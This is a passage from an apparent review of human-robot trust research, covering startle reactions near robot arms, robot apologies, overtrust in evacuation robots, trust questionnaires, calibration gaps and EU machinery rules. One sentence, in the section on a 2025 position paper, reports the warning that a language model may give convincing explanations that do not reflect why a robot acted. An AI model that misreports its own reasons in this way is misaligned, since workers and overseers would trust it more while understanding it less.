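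The largest force, about 20 N, was a seventh of the 140 N limit for clamping a hand. It was also an average over the walk, whereas the limits apply to peaks. The participants started the contact themselves and could let go at any time. A worker struck unexpectedly by a robot arm has no such control, so these results provide little evidence about trust after a collision.

The stress measurements are harder to interpret. Brief increases in skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, can be a sign of stress. These increases were larger with linked arms (p = 0.012) and forearm contact (p = 0.026) than without contact, but only when the team used sitting as the baseline. With walking alone as the baseline, no two conditions differed significantly. The number of increases did not change significantly either, and average heart rate was 79 beats per minute with the robot and 78 before. The robot's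 warm surface may also have affected the sensor on the hand. If the effect is real, resting a forearm on the robot made people slightly more tense, even though they rated it as safer than walking without contact.

Leven and colleagues also treated closeness as a sign of trust. For each kind of contact, they worked out the nearest and farthest positions in which a person could walk. Participants usually walked about halfway between the two, but with linked arms they walked about 70% of the way from the nearest position to the farthest (p < 0.01). This is weak evidence of distrust. The available range with linked arms was only 13 cm, so they were less than 3 cm past the halfway point, and the laser scanner that measured their position tracked their legs, sometimes only one leg.

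Making a robot feel safe to touch could conflict with making it safe. Leven and colleagues cite an experiment by Fitter and Kuchenbecker in which people clapped hands with a robot and thought it was safer when its arm was stiffer. A stiff arm gives way less in a collision, so a designer who stiffened the arm to make people feel safer might increase the contact force.

### When a surprised person jerks

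Being startled is the clearest way discomfort can lead to physical risk. A startled person may jerk a hand towards the robot, and both formulas for safe movement depend on how fast the person moves.

The separation formula assumes a steady walking speed of 1.6 m/s, so it is least reliable for a sudden jerk of the hand when a slow robot works close to a person. Suppose a startled hand moves at 3 m/s, but no farther than an arm's length of 0.6 m. With the example values used earlier, the formula leaves 0.64 m for the person's movement before a robot arm moving at 1 m/s stops, which is just enough. At 0.25 m/s, the robot takes only 0.175 s to react and stop, so the formula leaves 0.28 m. The hand covers 0.53 m in that time. The extra 0.25 m is more than the 0.2 m of allowances, so the hand reaches the arm before the arm stops.

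Force limits do not solve this. If a free hand jerks at 2 m/s into an arm moving towards it at 0.26 m/s, the earlier collision formula gives a force of about 430 N, well above the 280 N limit for brief contact. The force would be about 380 N even if the arm were stationary, so slowing the robot cannot bring it below the limit, although padding would help.

Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, tried to prevent surprise. Twenty-nine participants sat at a tablet and answered a quiz about handling robots safely while a small robot arm moved in squares nearby. At some point the arm moved towards the participant and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the edge of the tablet. It approached at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Two people searched the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as jerking shoulders, a frozen posture or widened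 eyes. They agreed closely, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

From these results the team drew a line for the speed at which about 15% of approaches would surprise someone. The speeds in their follow-up test fit a simple formula:

speed limit (in m/s) = 0.03 + 1.5 × distance (in m)

Within 30 cm of the person, the robot moves at the lowest of three speeds: the speed needed for the task, the limit based on injury data, and the speed given by this formula. Like the heart-rate rule described earlier, the formula can slow the robot but never speed it up.

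The team tested the controller on 11 new people, again with two observers.

| Distance from tablet | Speed | Reactions, first observer | Reactions, second observer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 cm | 0.41 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.26 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.11 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the method worked at five of the six distances, but by the first observer's count it worked at only four. At the closest distance, the arm moved at just 3 cm/s and stopped about 4 cm from the participant's fingertips, yet people still reacted in a quarter to a half of the approaches. Slowing down apparently does not help much when the arm comes that close.

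The sample was also small. One reaction changes the result by about five percentage points, which implies roughly 20 approaches at each distance. With one reaction in 20 approaches, the true rate could still be about 20%.

Dangerous jerks must be rarer than the table suggests, because it also counts widened eyes and raised eyebrows, which can't put a hand in the arm's path. But the results of the first experiment leave out the arm's first approach to each person, which produced far more reactions because nobody expected it. In a factory, unexpected movements are the ones to worry about, and the 15% figure describes people who know that the arm will come. If that rate held all day, a worker approached once a minute would react 72 times in an eight-hour shift, though people would presumably get used to the arm long before that.

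### How errors change trust

Many experimenters have made robots fail on purpose or changed the robots' appearance or behavior. A 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments. According to Rezaei Khavas, they found that the robot's characteristics affected trust most, followed by the task and surroundings, and then the person's characteristics. Hancock and colleagues also found that the robot's performance was more strongly associated with trust than its appearance was.

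That is encouraging, because it suggests that people judge robots largely by what they do. However, workers can judge only the performance they see. A dropped part is obvious, but they may not notice that a brake has become slower until somebody needs it. Workers could therefore keep trusting a robot that has a dangerous fault, yet lose most of their trust in one after a harmless mistake.

*Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021) tested whether the timing of an error also matters, since an early failure could spoil a person's first impression. In the experiment, 27 young adults played a quiz game with a robot. Some met a faulty version at the beginning and the others at the end. The order had no detectable effect on perceived safety, trust, comfort or sense of control. With 13 or 14 people in each group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only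 large differences, of about one standard deviation or more.

Each participant also played with versions of the robot designed to cause discomfort, take away control or create distrust. These versions lowered the ratings as intended, and people who trusted the robot less also tended to feel less safe. Brief unpredictable behaviour had no effect as long as the robot still did its main job. This finding from a quiz partner may not apply to an industrial arm, which could hit someone with a brief unpredictable movement.

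### What an apology repairs

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (December 2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tracked people's trust in a robot after it succeeded, failed and apologised. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that carried an arm and a small screen. In one task it brought them foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. The screen showed a happy face after a success. After a failure, participants rated their trust before the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

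| Average trust (0–100) | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Trust was 65.3 before anyone worked with the robot. In the delivery task, it fell by 19.5 points after the failure and regained 8.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44%. In the counting task, the recovery was 38%.

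The apology may not explain all of the recovery in trust. Every participant received it, so nobody knows how far trust would have recovered if the robot had stayed silent and the researchers had asked again. The robot's likeability is also easy to confuse with competence. Ratings of its warmth, such as whether it was friendly and communicated well, returned to the high 70s in the delivery task, while ratings of its competence recovered only from the low 50s to the low 60s.

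Between the failure and the second rating, the robot only apologised, so trust rose even though the robot had become no more reliable. Whether the higher trust was a mistake depends on how often the robot normally fails. If it succeeds 19 times out of 20, people who had just seen its one failure may have trusted it too little, and the apology moved them in the right direction. If it fails half the time, the apology made their judgement worse. The participants had seen only a handful of attempts, so they could not tell which was the case.

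In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) had people play a guessing game with a humanoid robot 32 cm tall, with a chocolate as the prize. Partway through, the robot became mean and began playing against its partner. It later admitted its faults, showed remorse and performed a series of helpful actions, which the researchers included so that the apology would not be only "cheap talk". Trust fell after the betrayal (p = 0.005) and rose again after the apology and helpful actions (p = 0.01).

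Moral trust, the belief that the robot is sincere and means well, fell clearly (p = 0.003), but the fall in trust in its performance was not clear (p = 0.07). Technical problems meant discarding 10 of the 24 participants, so the fall in performance trust could easily be real and the experiment too small to confirm it. Because the apology and good conduct were combined, it is also impossible to say which of them worked.

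An apology from an industrial arm would be useful for the information it contains. If the arm reports that its gripper slips on oily parts, the worker knows when to keep their hands clear, whereas "Sorry, I dropped the part" encourages them to carry on as before. The explanation might restore less trust overall, but it would help the worker rely on the arm when that is justified.

### Following a robot that has just failed

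Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots. In it, 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

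In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, by Robinette and colleagues, volunteers read an article behind a closed door while the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in. All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, although half of them had seen it make a mistake.

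All 13 people who had seen the robot make a mistake still followed it. The group is small, but the result is informative because if fewer than 79% of such people would follow the robot, the chance of all 13 doing so would be below 5%. Only errors during the emergency made participants question the robot, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Participants may not have believed the fire was real. Robinette and colleagues raised this objection themselves, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. They also suggested that students may trust technology more than other people do, that some participants were being polite, and that others thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Wagner (2021), a member of the original team, writes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm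 for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that convincing emergencies are hard to stage because participants know they are in an experiment, ethics boards will not allow real danger, and word spreads quickly around a university.

Following the robot may also have been sensible. It pointed away from a smoke-filled hallway, and a person could reasonably prefer an unfamiliar exit to a smoky one without trusting the robot much. Getting lost on the way to a meeting room is weak evidence that a robot does not know where the fire exits are. Heading for the dark room is therefore better evidence of overtrust than going to the back exit, but fewer people did it than the 26 who went to the back exit.

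Some explanations accept that the behaviour was real. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the team guessed that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may hand responsibility for the decision to the robot. It also notes that in earlier virtual experiments by the same researchers, people did not follow a robot that had failed. The robot's physical presence may also have mattered, since Rezaei Khavas cites studies in which people were more willing to obey a robot in the same room, even when its commands were irrational.

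Wagner describes a later virtual experiment that gave a more moderate result. Remote participants saw an emergency and chose whether to follow a robot to an exit on the right. The robot either led them all the way or was one of several that stood still and pointed. Some participants had seen the robot make a mistake earlier, and some saw a crowd running to the left.

| What participants saw | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
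| --- | --- | --- |
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake did lower trust here, though 60% still followed the robot that led them. People gave more weight to a crowd than to the robot's record, and the two together almost eliminated overtrust. This suggests that people follow a faulty robot partly because they have no other information.

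In the closest physical follow-up, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed. This makes it much less likely that the original result was a fluke of one small sample. But the experiment compared individuals with groups and one way of guiding them with another, so it is stronger evidence that people follow a robot in an alarm than that they ignore its earlier failures. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, states that the earlier work left many factors unexplored.

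Workers beside a robot arm, by contrast, know the building, have seen the robot thousands of times and usually have colleagues to ask. The parallel is strongest for a new or temporary worker during a breakdown, when an alarm is sounding and a screen on the robot shows what to do next.

### A friendlier robot with the same results

A robot can also gain trust when it has no failure to make up for. In the pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau had people solve a mystery with a small talking robot at Laurentian University in Canada. In the first task, people had five minutes to identify a suspect by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the second, they had ten minutes to work out a location from technical logs, and could ask the robot for help. One version of the robot mostly answered questions, while a responsive version also offered help, encouraged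 people and acknowledged their frustration. An AI system ran both versions without a human operator.

Heron and Lau excluded five of the 29 participants from the main analysis because speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of their exchanges. That left 10 people with the neutral robot and 14 with the responsive one.

| | Neutral robot | Responsive robot | p value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
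| Trust, industrial scale (0–100) | 39 | 67 | 0.004 |
| Trust, general scale (0–100) | 59 | 77 | 0.022 |
| Task accuracy | 60% | 66% | 0.47 |

People who worked with the responsive robot rated it as more reliable, at 65 compared with 40, although their answers were not significantly more accurate. Across all participants, trust did not correlate significantly with how well they did. It correlated much more strongly with the robot's expressions of empathy, at 0.65 on one of the two scales.

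The study is too small to show that the two robots were equally useful. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −13 to +25 percentage points, so the responsive robot could have been considerably more helpful. In the task that depended on the robot, 9 of 14 people found the right suspect with the responsive robot and 3 of 10 with the neutral one (p = 0.10). The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges and the neutral one in 68%, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

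No-shows also disrupted the random assignment, and sessions with the responsive robot lasted about two minutes longer. When Heron and Lau included all 29 people, the estimated effect on trust fell to about 7 points on each scale, with intervals that included zero. They present the work as exploratory. It shows that trust can rise by a large amount without a measurable improvement in results, so a higher trust score does not prove that a robot is more competent.

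A manufacturer could add an encouraging voice to a factory robot arm and report that workers trust it more, without changing the arm's stopping distance. If the voice led workers to watch the arm less closely, they would be less safe.

### From attitude to injury

Of these experiments, the one on startle is most directly relevant to injury, because it recorded bodily reactions close to a moving arm, and a startled person's jerk can make both the separation distance and the force limit ineffective. In the evacuation experiments, which also recorded actions, people walked where a robot sent them, and in a real fire some would have walked towards a dead end.

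The experiments on apologies, responsive conversation and the order of faults measured attitudes, through people's ratings of a robot, and none of the robots put anyone at much physical risk. The walking study measured real contact, but the forces were far too low to injure anyone, so its results are about comfort. Rahman's handover experiment suggests that attitudes can affect how people move, since those with little trust moved more cautiously. If people who trust a robot too much move less cautiously, that would matter more for injury.

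Researchers could test that link without endangering anyone. A padded arm could hand parts to volunteers, fail visibly but harmlessly, and apologise to half of them. Cameras would record how often people looked at the moving arm and how close their hands came to it over the next few hundred handovers. With about 64 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If the people who heard the apology reached in earlier than the others while the arm kept failing as often, the apology would have increased their exposure to the next fault.

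## Whether trust can be measured as a safety requirement

An inspector can fail a robot arm because it takes too long to stop, but failing one because of trust would require a way to measure trust and a value at which it becomes dangerous. Researchers have measured trust with questionnaires, motion sensors and body signals, and the results are often good enough to compare two versions of a robot in an experiment. But most of these measurements don't account for how reliable the robot is, so a high score could come from a worker whose trust is justified or from one who trusts the robot too much and is at risk of injury.

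### What the questionnaires ask

Story and colleagues measured trust with a scale that Charalambous (2014) developed in a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University. Charalambous first interviewed 21 people who had taken pipes from two industrial robots, and turned their comments into 24 statements. Then 155 students and staff at two universities did a short assembly task with one of three robots and rated each statement from 1 to 5. The smallest robot could lift 20 kg and the largest 200 kg. People working with the largest robot pinned an aircraft part in place while the robot stayed still. A laser scanner stopped the robot if anyone entered its working zone while it was moving.

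Charalambous then removed statements that did not fit well with the rest and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. Ten statements remained, in three groups:

- four on safe cooperation, for example whether the robot's size was intimidating and whether it might hurt the person
- four on the reliability of the robot and its gripper, for example whether the gripper would drop a part
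- two on how the robot moved and how fast it picked things up

The answers add up to a score between 10 and 50. The consistency of the statements is 0.80 in the first group and 0.71 in the second, both above the customary minimum of 0.7, but only 0.61 in the third.

The HRI Scale Database is an online catalogue that checks questionnaires on human-robot interaction (HRI) against 13 guidelines. According to its 2024 entry, *A Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, the scale meets 11 of them. It misses one because 155 people are too few for 24 statements under a guideline of ten people per statement. It misses the other because Charalambous reported no test of validity, which would show whether the score is related to something else that trust should affect. Without such a test, we don't know whether a worker who scores 45 stands closer to the arm or watches it less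 than one who scores 35.

The first group of statements also measures perceived safety more than trust, so a quieter arm could score higher even if workers were no more willing to rely on it.

The other main instrument, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, is for robots of all kinds. Schaefer developed it by cutting more than 150 candidate items to 40, using expert review and statistical tests. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, act consistently, malfunction or be dependable. The score is the average of their answers, from 0 to 100, with the negative items reversed. Some items are hard to answer for a factory arm, such as how often it will "know the difference between friend and foe" or keep classified information secure.

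According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), the scale meets only four of the 13 guidelines. Schaefer's paper does not define trust, report a measure of consistency or analyse how the items group together. Unlike Charalambous, Schaefer reported a test of validity.

A short version supposedly has 14 items, but the paper identifies only 11. Other researchers have used a 14-item version that adds functioning successfully, malfunctioning and having errors. A laboratory that relied on the list of 11 would therefore leave out the items that deal most directly with failure. None of the 14 items is about whether the robot might hurt someone.

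### High scores and conflicting scores

In the experiment by Story and colleagues, average trust was near the top of the Charalambous scale in every setting. A worker who scores 48 can gain only two more points, however much more they come to rely on the robot. This ceiling effect is a particular problem for safety because overtrusting workers are likely to score near the top, where differences in trust barely affect the score.

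In Charalambous's own trials, the average answer on the trust scale was about 4 out of 5 for all three robots, with no significant difference between them, although one could lift ten times as much as another. Perhaps the laser scanner made people feel equally safe with each robot, or perhaps the scale is not sensitive enough to detect a difference. The trials varied the type of robot but not how often it failed, so they can't show how far the score would fall if a robot began dropping parts.

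Two scales can also give conflicting results for the same robot. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) had people read a short account of the evacuation experiment described earlier, including the robot's first mistake, and then fill in several trust questionnaires. These are the averages for 35 people who had to answer every item.

| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Average | Position between lowest and highest possible score |
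| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance Intention Scale | The person's own willingness to rely on the robot | 2.87 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 31% |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI, short version | How often the robot behaves in certain ways | 7.05 on eleven steps from 0 to 100% | 60–70% |
| Multidimensional Measure of Trust, first part | Whether the robot is capable and reliable | 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 45% |
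| Multidimensional Measure of Trust, second part | Whether the robot is sincere and ethical | 4.03 on a scale from 1 to 7 | About 50% |

(The range for the second scale depends on whether the team numbered the steps from 0 or from 1.)

The same people in the same situation appear to distrust the robot on the first scale and trust it fairly well on the second. These answers are compatible, because someone could reasonably expect a robot to work properly 70% of the time and still refuse to follow it in a fire. A 30% chance of failure is far too high when the alternative is a marked exit. A safety requirement would have to specify which judgement it was about.

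Some items also make no sense for some robots. In an earlier part of the study, 78 people could mark any item as not applicable. Nearly half did so for "principled" because they thought it does not describe robots at all. Over a third of those who used Schaefer's scale said that providing appropriate information did not apply to this robot. Among people who did rate items about character, some rated the robot highly for honesty because they thought a robot cannot lie, while others rated it low because they thought it has no feelings.

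Forcing people to answer every item did not noticeably change the average scores. But on Schaefer's scale, people who had to answer were more likely to give 0% to items that others had marked as not applicable. This could distort the score of a silent factory arm. Three of the 14 items in the scale's short version concern feedback, information and communication. If a worker gives 0% for those three and perfect answers for the other 11, the arm scores 79 out of 100. Adding a loudspeaker could raise the score by up to 21 points without making the arm safer.

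### Estimating trust from movement and body signals

Workers can't fill in a questionnaire during a handover, so some researchers try to estimate trust from how people move. The most detailed recent attempt for industrial arms is *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, which uses the preference method described earlier. Fourteen students and researchers in Italy held a beaker while a robot arm poured the contents of another beaker into it. The team told participants that the beakers contained hazardous chemicals, but they actually contained coarse salt.

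Each person did the task 16 times and compared each new movement with the best one so far, which gave 15 judgements per person, or 210 in total. These judgements were the labels that the model had to learn to predict.

The model used six measurements:

- how directly the person faced the task
- how far their head moved from its starting position
- the delay between the robot's first movement and theirs
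- how well the speed of their hand matched the arm's
- how smoothly the arm moved
- how sharply its path curved

The team also measured attention to the arm's tool, but dropped it because it overlapped with attention to the task. For each judgement, the model used the differences between the two movements on the remaining measurements to predict which one the person preferred. The best version combined three standard classifiers and was right 84% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

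The 84% accuracy is weak evidence because most of the data were artificial. The team generated 630 extra samples from the 210 real ones and gave each the label most common among its five nearest real neighbours. The paper describes this step before splitting the data into training and test sets, so about three-quarters of the test samples were probably artificial too. Their labels follow a simple rule that a classifier can easily learn. If the model got 95% of the artificial samples right, it would need only 51% on the real ones to reach 84% overall, and 51% is no better than guessing. Its accuracy on real samples may well be higher, but the overall figure does not establish that.

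The paper also describes no test on people whose data the model had not seen. The team split the data by sample, so judgements from the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. A factory would need the model to work for a new employee on their first day. One could test this by training the model on 13 people, testing it on the fourteenth and repeating this for each person.

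Results may well be worse in such a test, because the same behaviour meant different things in different people. One participant tended to prefer a new movement when they paid more attention to the task, and another when they paid less. Across the group, a clear fall in attention usually went with a preference for the new movement. The team proposes combining such signals into a continuous trust score that the robot could use to adjust its behaviour. For many people, that score would rise when they stopped watching the pouring, although a safety engineer would be concerned by that loss of attention.

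Each label also records only which of two movements a person trusts more. Someone who distrusts both still has to choose one, so the model cannot show whether a person trusts the robot enough or too much.

Other teams use body signals. In *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, 50 people played a game with a robot while sensors recorded their brain activity, skin conductance, breathing and eyes. The researchers wanted to separate a person's general tendency to trust from the trust they learn through experience. In *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) describe a model that combines facial expressions, voice and heart rate with people's own ratings to sort trust into three levels. Like heart rate alone, these signals can change for reasons other than trust.

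Rezaei Khavas and colleagues found that most models of trust apply to one type of robot or task, and that there was no common way to compare the models' accuracy. Many also estimate trust partly from the robot's performance, on the assumption that people trust a robot more when it works well. This is a problem for safety because the danger arises when trust does not follow performance.

### The gap between belief and reliability

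The idea of calibrated trust can be expressed as a number. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, define a robot's reliability as the probability that it will do a task successfully, and a person's trust as their estimate of that probability. The calibration gap is the difference:

calibration gap = person's estimate of the success rate − true success rate

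A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is undertrust. Both numbers have to refer to the same task, because a worker can judge one function of the arm correctly and misjudge another.

Suppose two workers at different plants take metal parts from robot arms, A and B, once a minute, or 480 times in an eight-hour shift. Both workers score 43 out of 50 on the Charalambous trust scale, and both think their arm drops one part in 1,000. In fact, arm A drops one in 10,000 and arm B drops one in 500. Both workers have a hand under the part in one handover out of ten.

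| | Worker beside arm A | Worker beside arm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust score | 43 | 43 |
| Worker's estimate of the success rate | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| True success rate | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| Calibration gap | −0.09 percentage points | +0.10 percentage points |
| Parts dropped per shift | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Parts dropped onto the hand | One in 208 shifts | One in 10 shifts |

The two workers have identical trust scores, but the second gets hit 20 times as often. The calibration gap does differ in sign between them, but in percentage points it looks negligible for both. For rare failures, comparing the failure rate each worker expects with the actual rate is more useful. The first worker thinks drops are ten times as common as they really are, and the second thinks they are half as common as they really are.

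Experience corrects such errors slowly. The worker beside arm B has a 38% chance of finishing the first shift without seeing a drop, though workers can learn over time how often a gripper slips. Safety functions such as braking fail far less often, too rarely for workers to learn the rate from experience. At performance level d, a worker who spent 70,000 hours beside a robot, roughly a whole career, would have less than a 7% chance of ever seeing a dangerous failure.

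A robot's messages can change trust much faster, in either direction. Perkins and colleagues tested this in an online search-and-rescue game. In each of ten rounds, people decided whether to accept a robot's results before seeing them. In one version the robot's results always earned points, and in another they always lost points. After the third round, the good robot began to warn that it would not identify targets accurately, and the number of people who accepted its results fell from 23 to 13. The bad robot apologised and promised to do better, and the number who accepted its results rose from 10 to 18.

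In both cases, the messages moved people away from the right decision. The ten people who stopped accepting the good robot's results gave up 300 points each in the next round, and the eight who started accepting the bad robot's results lost 100 each. Players began to ignore the messages after about two rounds. These results are preliminary and lack statistical tests, but the experiment recorded people's actions rather than their ratings. The results also suggest that a manufacturer could manipulate a trust measurement by showing workers a few well-chosen sentences shortly before the test, which could make them look better calibrated than they would be a week later.

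### Proposals for assessing trustworthiness

Three recent proposals try to make trust or trustworthiness something engineers can assess. The most complete is the October 2026 framework by Pagliarani and colleagues. They want robot makers to report a profile of separate measurements for a stated group of users and a stated task, because a single trustworthiness score could hide a dangerous weakness behind good results elsewhere.

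For contact force, the measurement is a margin:

margin = 1 − force ÷ permitted force

If a robot presses with 105 N where the limit is 140 N, the margin is 0.25. A negative margin means the robot has exceeded the limit. When a person's movements are uncertain, the robot should predict a cautious lower bound for the margin, and engineers should check how often the true margin is lower. If the designers accept a lower margin in 5% of cases, it should occur in no more than about 50 out of 1,000 trials.

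Pagliarani and colleagues propose measuring people's expectations with something close to the calibration gap. Researchers ask users to estimate, for example, how often the robot succeeds, how far it can sense or how hard it might press, and compare the answers with measured values. They report overestimates and underestimates separately, because the two could cancel out in an average. If half of the workers think an arm can sense a hand 20 cm farther away than it can, and the other half think 20 cm less, the average error is zero, but the workers who overestimate are in danger.

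In the same sessions, researchers would record how often people intervene, avoid the robot unnecessarily or pull away from it. Pagliarani and colleagues want both kinds of data because people can act differently from what they believe. They cite an experiment in which people rated a visibly faulty home robot as less reliable but still obeyed it, even when its requests had irreversible effects or invaded someone's privacy.

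This plan for measurement is sensible but has not yet been tested. The paper works through an imaginary case in which a humanoid hands a cup of water to a hospital patient, and it describes the measurements as candidates for future research. It sets no limit on the gap between belief and reality.

A 2025 position paper by Mazzola and colleagues discusses how robots could earn justified trust. They argue that a robot has to interpret what people are doing and make its own intentions and reasons understandable. They discuss speech, gestures, combinations of the two, and explanations that suit different users. They also warn that a language model may give a convincing explanation that does not reflect why the robot acted. A worker who believed such an explanation would trust the robot more but understand it less accurately. The paper contains no experiment and no measurement that an inspector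 could use.

The third proposal uses the word "trust" for something else. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, describes a humanoid that estimates the probability of an accident from warning signs, such as a slipping foot or a sudden twist of its torso. Its "trust" is one minus that probability, so it measures the robot's confidence in itself and does not involve the worker's opinion. The formula is:

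accident probability = (1 − e^(−1.2q)) ÷ (1 + e^(−1.6(m − 2)))

Here m is the number of different warning signs and q is how many times signs have occurred within a short period. In a simulated fall onto a person, the signs appeared one after another.

| Time | New warning sign | Accident probability | Robot's "trust" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Foot slips slightly | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.48 s | Torso twists suddenly | 0.46 | 0.54 |
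| 1.12 s | Centre of mass moves too far sideways | 0.81 | 0.19 |

When the score falls below 0.3, the robot cancels its next step, stretches out its arms and stiffens its joints. In the simulation, this prevented the fall. But with these settings, the robot responds only after at least three kinds of warning sign have appeared, because two kinds keep the probability below 0.5 no matter how often they recur.

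Wen derived the warning signs from 126 events in publications, industrial reports and online videos, but chose the numbers in the formula to show that the method could work. Because the collection contains only events that became hazardous, it doesn't show how often robots display the same signs and recover. Without that frequency, one can't say that a certain combination of signs leads to an accident 81% of the time. Wen calls the simulation a proof of concept and claims no experimental validation.

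Of the three proposals, only Wen's has been run at all, and that was in a simulation without a real robot or worker.

### What EU law requires

European law addresses stress more directly than trust. The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Among the health and safety requirements in its Annex III, the one on moving parts covers both dangerous contact and the psychological stress that interacting with a machine can cause. Manufacturers must adapt their preventive measures to whether people only share a space with the machine or interact with it.

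Under a separate requirement on ergonomics, manufacturers must reduce discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress to the minimum possible, as they had to under the old directive. A new provision in this requirement covers machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour evolves by itself. Where relevant, these machines must respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are going to do in a way that operators can understand.

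Manufacturers usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are European standards listed by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal. A machine that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. But the regulation contains no unit, limit or test for psychological stress, and the numerical limits for collaborative applications in ISO 10218 concern distance, speed, force and pressure. Because there is no agreed limit for stress, a manufacturer has to justify its design in the risk assessment, for example by explaining why a robot arm does not force workers to keep up with it.

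The stress requirement also does not cover overtrust. An arm that frightens people may violate it, but an arm that people trust too much causes them no stress. The duty to communicate planned actions is more relevant to overtrust, because a worker who knows what the arm will do next has less need to guess.

### How the measurements compare with stopping distance

Trust scores, calibration gaps and reliance behaviour meet the four requirements for a testable safety property to very different degrees.

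| | Trust score | Calibration gap | Reliance behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise definition | No, scales measure different things | Yes, for one named task | Yes, for one named action |
| Repeatable measurement | Partly, if everyone uses the same scale in the same way | Yes for the robot, uncertain for the worker's estimate | Probably, with cameras and clear rules for counting |
| Threshold tied to harm | None | None so far | Can be calculated for some hazards |
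| Evidence about rare failures | None | Possible for dropped parts, not for safety functions | Possible, but takes days or weeks |

The robot's side of the calibration gap is easy to test for ordinary faults. To show with 95% confidence that an arm drops fewer than one part in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 handovers without a drop, which takes 50 hours at one a minute. The worker's side is harder to test because few people can say whether a gripper works 99.8% or 99.99% of the time. It would be better to ask how many parts they expect it to drop in a month, but nobody has established how much their answers would vary from week to week.

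Reliance behaviour is the measure most like stopping distance, because a plant can use it directly to calculate risk. Suppose a plant decides that a part may fall on a worker's hand no more than once in 1,000 shifts. Arm B drops 0.96 parts per shift, so workers may have a hand under the part in at most one of every 960 handovers. The limit for arm A, which drops far fewer parts, would be one in 48. The plant could check arm B's limit with cameras. If nobody put a hand under a part in about 2,900 handovers, or six shifts, the plant could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 960.

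This calculation assumes that drops are no more likely when a hand is in the way. That may be wrong, because people tend to reach in when there is already a problem, such as a part that has begun to slip. Workers may also behave more carefully in front of a camera. The result is little help in explaining why they reach in, which could be because of overtrust, a tight production target or a badly placed shelf. The reason hardly affects the immediate risk of injury, since the hand is in the same place either way, but the plant needs to know it to choose a remedy.

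### Should calibration be a safety requirement?

The best argument for requiring calibration is that safety engineers already depend on what workers believe. They remove or guard against hazards where they can, and rely on instructions, warnings and training for the risks that remain. A calibration test would show whether the training worked. If most workers still thought after their introduction to arm B that it never dropped anything, the manufacturer would have to improve the introduction or the gripper. The test would be especially useful for robots with learned models, because a software update can change what the robot does well while workers' beliefs stay the same.

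The main argument against a calibration requirement is that accurate beliefs do not reliably produce careful behaviour. People followed the evacuation robot after seeing it fail, and a worker who knows that the arm drops one part in 500 may still reach under it when the line is behind schedule. The requirement could also shift responsibility onto workers. After an injury, a company that should have bought a better gripper could point out that the worker knew the failure rate. Test results would also soon be out of date, because months without an incident can make anyone less cautious.

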